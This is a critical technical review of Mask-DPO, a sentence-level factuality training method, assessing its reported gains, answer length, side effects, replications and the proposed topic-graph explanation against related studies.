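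The untrained model's answer has more detail that the document supports. It names the greenstone and mentions that Māori women wore the pendants and that collectors prize them. The trained model left out all three facts. It also left out some unsupported statements, such as the claim that the pendant brings good fortune. Leaving out such statements is the improvement Gu and colleagues wanted to show.

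One example cannot show how common this is, and Gu and colleagues do not report how many sentences received the No Fact label. If each of the trained model's 177 answers contained one fact-free sentence, removing those sentences would leave 371 correct out of 532, and the score would fall from 77% to 70%. The untrained model's score would also fall if its answers contained such sentences, so the effect on the gain depends on how many more of them the trained model writes.

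The answers do not seem to have become mostly empty sentences. Dividing the number of claims FActScore counts by the number of sentences ANAH-v2 counts gives about 5.1 claims per sentence before training and 6.1 after. This evidence is weak because FActScore can count a vague statement about cultural importance as a claim.

True statements can also be filler if they do not address the question. Amatya and colleagues used a language model to remove irrelevant claims from the answers of several models trained for factuality. For methods that wrote long answers, this lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general questions. The untrained model's scores fell by similar amounts, 7 and 13 points, so most of this filler was there before factuality training. It inflates all the models' scores more than the differences between them.

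### Fewer claims in each answer

The Biography results hide a large change in how much the model writes. The totals below are sums of the average claim counts in Gu and colleagues' results:

| Model | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Total | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 16.83 | 31.57 | 48.40 | 30.29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with FactTune | 15.93 | 23.97 | 39.90 | 37.97% |
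| Llama-3.1-8B with Mask-DPO | 12.16 | 15.24 | 27.40 | 39.39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 23.58 | 31.59 | 55.17 | 40.47% |

After Mask-DPO training, the model made 43% fewer claims per biography. False claims fell by half, but true ones also fell by more than a quarter. The trained model's FActScore was nearly the same as that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but it made about half as many true claims, so the similar scores do not mean the two models are equally informative.

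Writing less does not explain the whole gain. If the model had dropped claims at random until 27.4 remained, about 9.5 of them would have been true. It kept 12.2 true claims, so it dropped false claims more often than true ones. It could have done this by learning new facts or by leaving out the details it was least sure of.

Mask-DPO left 8.7 fewer false claims per biography than FactTune, but also 3.8 fewer true ones. This tradeoff is good when errors are harmful, for example if someone will publish the biography without checking it, but worse for a reader who will check every claim and wants as many true ones as possible.

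On the ANAH questions, by contrast, the number of correct sentences rose from 461 to 548, even though the total fell from 937 to 709. The number of true claims per answer, as counted by FActScore, barely changed, from 5.95 to 5.90. The loss of true content is therefore clear only for biographies, which usually need far more detail than an answer about a single fact or object.

In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models that describe images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several reinforcement-learning methods that give one reward to a whole answer. The descriptions became more faithful to the images but less informative. When the prompt asked for detailed descriptions, the average number of facts fell from 41.63 to 31.65 with GRPO and to 24.31 with DAPO. Long and colleagues blame this on labels that covered too few of the objects that models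 mention, which left many true statements unrewarded, and on the fact that one error could lower the reward for every true statement in the same answer.

The second explanation resembles Gu and colleagues' own objection to whole-answer training, but Mask-DPO shortened biographies even though it uses sentence labels. A likely reason is that it ranks answers by their share of correct sentences, which can favour short ones, and nothing in the loss rewards the model for covering more of the subject.

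Long and colleagues include such a reward in their method, SCAPO, which scores each short piece of a description separately. A piece loses points for mentioning an object that is not in the image and gains points for real objects, with more for those not yet mentioned. A piece that names no object receives a small penalty, whereas Mask-DPO treats a sentence without facts as correct. On MS COCO images, SCAPO reduced the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 9.4%, while the share of labelled objects that the descriptions mentioned rose from 50.5% to 69.6%. This required labels for 160 kinds of object in each of 5,000 images, which would be hard to match for open-ended factual questions.

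Preference training does not always make answers less informative. In the same experiments, ordinary DPO slightly raised a score that combines faithfulness and coverage, from 76.5 to 77.7 on the AMBER benchmark and from 73.2 to 74.8 on MS COCO. Mask-DPO's effect on length may therefore depend more on how it selects answers than on its use of DPO.

Other recent work measures both accuracy and how much information a model gives. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models to check their own answers and abstain when unsure, and counts unnecessary refusals separately from appropriate ones. One rival method in its tests often had high precision but answered far fewer questions correctly on new datasets. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to meet a requested level of factuality and compares how much information different methods provide at each level. To make a similar comparison for Mask-DPO,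 researchers could have the untrained model, FactTune and Mask-DPO write biographies with the same number of claims and count the errors.

### Effects on other abilities

Gu and colleagues also tested whether factuality training harmed the model's performance in mathematics, science and programming:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.91% | 86.20% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 52.72% | 47.68% |
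| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.77% | 31.82% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.73% | 68.29% |
| MBPP (programming) | 71.21% | 70.04% |

The Mask-DPO paper describes the side effects as marginal. Scores fell by about five points on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and rose by about five points on GPQA, a science test. MATH's standard test set has 5,000 problems, so the model solved about 250 fewer, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The GPQA percentages match a version of the test with 198 questions, on which the model went from 53 correct answers to 63. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 50. The loss in mathematics is therefore the clearest side effect, and the gain in science may be noise.

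The model writes shorter biographies after Mask-DPO training, which could make it less useful, but the paper does not test general helpfulness as Lin and colleagues did for FLAME.

Instead, Gu and colleagues measured the quality of the writing by its perplexity under GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts each next token. The average fell from 44.20 to 34.91, which they interpret as a sign that the text may even have improved. However, low perplexity only means that text is easy to predict, and text becomes easier to predict when it repeats itself, uses stock phrases, or leaves out unusual names and exact dates. The hei-tiki answer could have lower perplexity because it repeats itself and leaves out details.

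### Tests by other researchers

Searches up to December 2026 found no independent replication of Mask-DPO, no tests on newer models and no copy of the ICLR reviews. Gu and colleagues trained only two models, Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM2-7B, and did not test whether the method helps larger ones. Those two and the other open models in their comparison all date from 2024.

*TD-DPO* (2026), a method for making models less likely to flatter or simply agree with users in conversations about autism care, includes a "masked DPO" baseline that differs from Mask-DPO. Its mask removes tokens that appear in both answers, whether or not they are true. This reduced the score on a sycophancy benchmark from 92.31 to 87.91 and made the answers longer and more repetitive. The result shows that removing terms from the loss can do harm, but it is little evidence about a mask that depends on factual labels.

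The closest independent evidence comes from Amatya and colleagues, who tried to reproduce five other factuality methods and could not fully reproduce any of them. Two are especially relevant, FLAME and FactAlign, the second of which adds sentence-level labels to a different preference loss. FLAME's biography score was higher than the published one (54.2% against 47.9%), but its win rate for helpfulness was lower (37.7% against 51.2%). FactAlign's released model improved on its starting point, but a version that Amatya and colleagues trained without the general-purpose part of the original data did not.

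They then trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that Gu and colleagues used, and graded the answers with a single scorer that checks claims against web search results:

| Model | Supported claims, biographies | Supported claims, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 59.8% |

None of these differences from the untrained model was statistically significant. Across all five methods, only two gains in accuracy were significant, both after irrelevant claims were removed. One gain was small, and the other came from a model that had learned to write extremely short answers.

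FLAME's result contrasts sharply with the one in the Mask-DPO paper, where FLAME raised the same Llama model's score from 49.19% to 62.96%. That experiment took its training and test questions from the same collection and used ANAH-v2 as the scorer. Amatya and colleagues used different training data and a different scorer. They also trained each method only once, updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and used less training than the original papers. These last three choices could have hidden real gains. Given their results, Mask-DPO's 28-point gain on ANAH questions is a poor guide to how it would perform on their benchmark, though the results do not show that it would fail there.

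## Whether the gains spread to new topics, and why

No training set can cover everything people ask about, so factuality training is most useful if it also improves answers on topics outside the training data. Gu and colleagues tested this on unseen ANAH topics and on biographies, and found improvements on both.

The training data contain almost no information about the test topics, because the model wrote all the answers itself and the labels only concern the training topics. For example, correcting a model's answers about pottery can't teach it the date of a battle. Any gain on new topics must therefore come from the model making better use of what it already knows or leaving out more doubtful statements.

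### More topics or more questions

Gu and colleagues reduced the training data in two ways, by removing topics and by removing questions from each topic:

| Training data | Share of full data | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | ANAH-v2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 894 topics, 3 questions each | 1/3 | 501.8 | 270.2 | 65.04% |
| 2,682 topics, 1 question each | 1/3 | 486 | 218 | 69.03% |
| 1,788 topics, 3 questions each | 2/3 | 518 | 206.2 | 71.56% |
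| 2,682 topics, 2 questions each | 2/3 | 444 | 164 | 73.03% |
| 2,682 topics, 3 questions each | all | 547.6 | 161.4 | 77.53% |

For the same number of questions, covering more topics gave a higher score, by 4.0 points with a third of the data and 1.5 points with two thirds. Gu and colleagues also note that the score rose faster when they added topics (6.5 and 6.0 points per step) than when they added questions (4.0 and 4.5 points). This is the same finding, because both series end with the same model at 77.53% and the one that starts lower has to rise more.

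Two Llama models trained on random halves of the data differed by only half a point, so the 4-point lead is probably real, but the 1.5-point lead is less certain.

Training on one question per topic gave 70% of the full gain over the untrained model's score of 49.19%, with a third of the work of writing and labelling answers. The extra data may not account for all of the remaining gain, because training on the full dataset also involved about three times as many updates. Gu and colleagues do not report a run that kept the number of updates fixed.

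### The topic-graph hypothesis

To explain why training on some topics helps with others, Gu and colleagues propose that a language model organises its knowledge as a graph in which each node is a topic and its facts. Topics that the model represents similarly are neighbours, and which topics are neighbours varies from model to model. In this account, the model hallucinates when it writes about one topic but uses facts from a neighbour, for example by crediting one Persian mathematician with another's book.

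In formal terms, suppose that the question and the sentences so far concern topic $v$. Let $h(v\to u)$ be the event that the next sentence wrongly gives facts that belong to topic $u$. An embedding $\phi$ represents each topic as a list of numbers, and $D$ is the distance between two such lists. The hypothesis is that

$$P(h(v\to u))\approx P(h(u\to v))\propto\frac{1}{D(\phi(u),\phi(v))}.$$

Close topics therefore leak into each other more often, and equally often in both directions. Training on $v$ makes leaks from $v$ to $u$ less likely, which corresponds to moving the two topics apart. Leaks from $u$ to $v$ also become less likely, so answers about $u$ improve even though the training data did not include $u$.

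The argument assumes that leaks are equally likely in both directions, but Gu and colleagues do not measure this. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes a similar error that can be more likely in one direction. When a common fact and a rarer one share much of their wording, a model can ignore the words that distinguish the rarer fact and answer with the common one. If most leaks are of this kind, correcting answers about a famous topic would do little to improve answers about its obscure neighbours. The hypothesis also does not cover errors that do not come from a neighbouring topic, such as an invented date.

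Gu and colleagues add that the mask makes each correction more precise. But they didn't run the scaling test or their tests of the hypothesis with ordinary DPO, so the results are about factuality training in general and don't isolate the mask's contribution.

### Training on near and far topics

If corrections spread between neighbours, training on topics close to the test topics should help more than training on distant ones. Gu and colleagues computed an embedding for every topic from the output of a model's last hidden layer. They assigned each training topic to the nearest test topic, split each resulting cluster into a nearer and a farther half, and merged the halves into one near group and one far group. They then trained a separate model on each group. They repeated the test with embeddings from other models, including OpenAI's Text-Embedding-3-Large, and with random halves as a baseline:

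| Model trained | Source of embeddings | Far half | Near half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.94% | 73.43% | 4.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-7B | 68.97% | 69.19% | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenAI | 71.32% | 72.17% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none (two random halves) | 70.60% | 71.11% | 0.51 |
| InternLM2-7B | InternLM2-7B | 64.99% | 67.42% | 2.43 |
| InternLM2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.32% | 64.97% | 0.65 |
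| InternLM2-7B | OpenAI | 65.59% | 66.84% | 1.25 |
| InternLM2-7B | none (two random halves) | 64.78% | 65.55% | 0.77 |

The near half did better every time, and the gap was largest when the embeddings came from the model being trained. With other embeddings, the gaps were about as small as those between random halves. Gu and colleagues conclude that the graph exists and differs from model to model.

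This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but it is still weak. Llama's near half scored 2.3 points above the better random half and its far half 1.7 points below the worse one, as the hypothesis predicts. InternLM's near half also beat both random halves, by at least 1.9 points, but its far half scored between them, so training on distant topics was no worse for InternLM than training on random ones. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between repeated runs, and one pair of random halves per model gives only a rough idea of that variation.

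It is also unclear what the embeddings measure. OpenAI's embedding model is designed to measure how similar texts are in meaning, so it should have produced a clear gap if corrections spread between topics with similar content. Llama's last layer is mainly used to predict the next token, so closeness between topics in that layer might reflect how familiar a name is, or whether it belongs to a person or a place.

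Gu and colleagues also grouped the training data by embeddings of the questions instead of the topics. The far half scored 71.69% and the near half 71.92%, which they take as evidence that the graph does not consist of questions. However, a question usually names its topic, so closeness between questions should partly reflect closeness between topics, and the gap should be larger than 0.23 points. Both halves also scored higher than both random halves, which suggests that scores can vary by about a point for reasons unrelated to distance.

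Training on the far half raised Llama's score by almost 20 points, compared with 24 for the near half, so about four fifths of the improvement did not require the nearest topics. Some topics in the far half may still have been fairly close to the test topics, since Gu and colleagues only split each cluster in two, but most of the gain seems to come from something more general than corrections on nearby topics.

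### Choosing the best of many answers

Gu and colleagues also argue that training changed the model's knowledge, not just how likely it is to give each answer. Their evidence comes from best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers to each question and ANAH-v2 picks the highest-scoring one. If training only made good answers more likely, the untrained model should catch up given enough attempts.

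| Answers per question | Untrained | Mask-DPO | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.79% | 70.67% | 22.9 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 73.38% | 89.80% | 16.4 | 2.6 |
| 32 | 76.30% | 90.53% | 14.2 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 76.93% | 92.81% | 15.9 | 3.2 |
| 128 | 79.42% | 93.47% | 14.1 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 80.98% | 94.09% | 13.1 | 3.2 |

The gap between the trained and untrained models shrinks from 22.9 to 13.1 points as the number of answers increases, mostly within the first 32 answers. Gu and colleagues nonetheless say that it does not gradually close, unlike in work on mathematical reasoning by Havrilla and colleagues, where the scores before and after training converged. The relative difference in error rates grows, with the untrained model's error rate 1.8 times the trained model's with one answer and 3.2 times with 256. Because scores near 100% have little room to rise, neither measure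 shows whether the two models are converging.

The untrained model's best of 32 answers scores 76.30%, close to the trained model's 77.53% with a single answer, generated by always picking the most probable token. The preferred answers in training were also the best of 32. This fits a simpler explanation, that training taught the model to give its better answers on the first try.

That explanation is incomplete, because the trained model's best answer out of 16 scores higher than the untrained model's best out of 256. The trained model evidently writes some answers that the untrained model rarely or never produces. These answers don't necessarily contain new knowledge, since an answer with two safe sentences can score 100%, and Gu and colleagues do not report how long the selected answers were. Picking the highest score out of 256 also favours answers that ANAH-v2 wrongly marks as correct,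 and the trained model may produce more of those.

Short questions with one right answer avoid the problem, because a vague answer counts as wrong. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two other models on such questions, rewarding only correct answers. They removed test questions that asked for a fact in the training set. Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30.15% to 46.39%. The trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. When both had 256 attempts, the gap between them was much smaller. Yang and colleagues conclude that training mainly made existing knowledge easier to recall.

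The experiment shows that training can improve recall of facts it never covered, and that this gain doesn't come from shorter answers. But ordinary DPO raised Llama's accuracy only to 30.48%. The mask would not have helped, because each answer was a single statement and left nothing to remove. Mask-DPO may therefore improve long answers more by changing what the model includes than by improving its recall.

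### Distances between topics and entities

Gu and colleagues also looked for changes inside the model. They took 200 preference pairs from the training data, extracted the entities (such as names of people and places) from both answers, and measured the average distance from the entities' embeddings to the topic's. After training, this distance fell by 1.97 for preferred answers and rose by 4.09 for rejected ones. The paper doesn't give the original distances, so it is hard to tell whether these changes are large.

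The change is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it was measured on the same pairs the model had trained on, so many kinds of successful training could produce it. A test of the hypothesis would measure distances for neighbouring topics outside the training data.

### Whether the model learns a general habit of caution

Training might instead teach the model a habit that applies to any topic, such as writing less, staying vague or leaving out details it is unsure of. If so, gains should be similar however far a topic is from the training topics, and the model should make fewer true statements as well as fewer false ones. If corrections spread through a topic graph, gains should shrink with distance from the training topics, and the number of true statements should stay about the same.

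Neither account fully explains Mask-DPO's results. In the near and far test, distance had some effect, but the gain was still large without the nearest topics. The fully trained model wrote more correct sentences on ANAH questions than the untrained model, yet its biographies became much shorter and lost true claims. With two questions per topic, the model wrote slightly fewer correct sentences than before training (444 against 461), so its score rose only because it wrote fewer incorrect ones. Both accounts can explain why more topics help, since a wider range covers more neighbours and also gives more varied examples of a general habit.

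*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) includes a control that Gu and colleagues lack. The researchers fine-tuned models on shortened versions of their own answers, keeping either only the claims that a reference document supported or a similar number of claims chosen at random. For Mistral-7B, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 29.6% before training to 53.4% with random claims and 69.5% with supported ones. Learning to write short answers and to decline some questions was therefore enough for about 60% of the gain. On medical terms, the share rose from 34.6% to 41.1% with random claims and 60.9% with supported ones, so the random version gave only about a quarter of the gain. The effect of shorter answers and declined questions therefore depends on the subject.

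The gains also carried over between subjects that are not obviously related. Training Mistral on book and film plots raised its biography score to about 68%, almost as much as training on biographies did. But the model declined 45–50% of the biography requests, compared with 1% before training, and the biographies it did write contained about 14 claims instead of 63. This looks much more like a general habit of saying less than like corrections spreading between related topics.

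Caution can still depend on what a model knows. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-4B on general conversations after removing claims that the model could not reliably recall. Its FActScore on biographies of 500 people was 76.4%, compared with 34.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. This version of FActScore counts a refusal as fully correct, and the model refused 252 times, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning. It also made half as many supported claims. Becker and colleagues attribute the higher score to a more conservative policy, but almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinarily fine-tuned model had hallucinated. In the answers the model did give, 56.2% of claims were supported, up from 36.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

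### How far factuality training carries over

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, found much weaker transfer than Gu and colleagues did. They trained two Llama models on about 2,700 preference pairs each, all from biographies of famous people, and tested them on other tasks. The results for DPO were:

| Test | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, after | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after |
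|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.11% | 87.35% | 86.37% | 91.94% |
| Long answers on other subjects | 60.37% | 62.37% | 69.14% | 72.32% |
| Questions with a false premise | 22.99% | 36.18% | 82.91% | 56.01% |
| Short factual questions | 68.09% | 65.11% | 74.29% | 70.21% |

Long answers on other subjects improved by two to three points, while short answers became less accurate. After training, Llama-3's biographies contained more correct facts (35.77 on average, up from 33.86) and fewer errors (3.20, down from 5.43), so writing less does not explain the gains.

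Yuan and colleagues then measured how much the training had changed Llama-2's choice of words by comparing how highly the trained and untrained models ranked each token in the trained model's answers. Rankings changed almost three times as often in biographies as in long answers on other subjects. The researchers conclude that transfer was weak because the training barely affected the model's behaviour outside biographies. This fits the idea that gains shrink as topics get further from the training data, and counts against the idea that the model learned a habit that applies equally to all topics. However, the tests differed from the training data in type of task as well as topic.

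With more biography pairs, scores on long answers soon stopped rising, and accuracy on short questions fell sharply. Gu and colleagues' scores kept rising with more data, perhaps because their 2,682 topics were much more varied than a set of famous people. Together, the two studies suggest that the variety of topics matters more than the amount of data.

Yuan and colleagues' method, APEFT, adds preference pairs about single facts that the model gets right only some of the time. This raised Llama-3's accuracy on short questions from 70.21% to 77.27%, but lowered its score on long answers about other subjects from 72.32% to 69.49%. Feedback on individual facts therefore doesn't always make long answers more accurate.

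### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but failed to recall 26–34% directly. Missing knowledge caused a larger share of errors in smaller models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama probably has less unused knowledge to recover, so leaving out doubtful claims may account for more of its improvement.

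*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) also supports the explanation that training improves access to knowledge the model already has. In one experiment, training on rare facts helped models produce common facts that they couldn't produce before, even though the two sets covered different kinds of relation.

Few researchers have looked inside a model to see how training affects the facts it stores. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded each model's internal activity as it processed a true statement, copied parts of that activity in while it processed a false one, and noted where this pushed the model towards judging the false statement true. These locations were almost identical in the two versions, with correlations of at least 0.98. Copying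 activity from the base model into the tuned one almost always had this effect, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that training left facts stored in the same places but created new ways of representing them.

A claim that training changed a model's knowledge can mean several things, and best-of-N scores don't distinguish between them. Du and colleagues studied general instruction tuning, which is much more extensive than Mask-DPO's few hundred updates. Running their test on Llama before and after Mask-DPO would show more directly whether training changed how the model represents facts.
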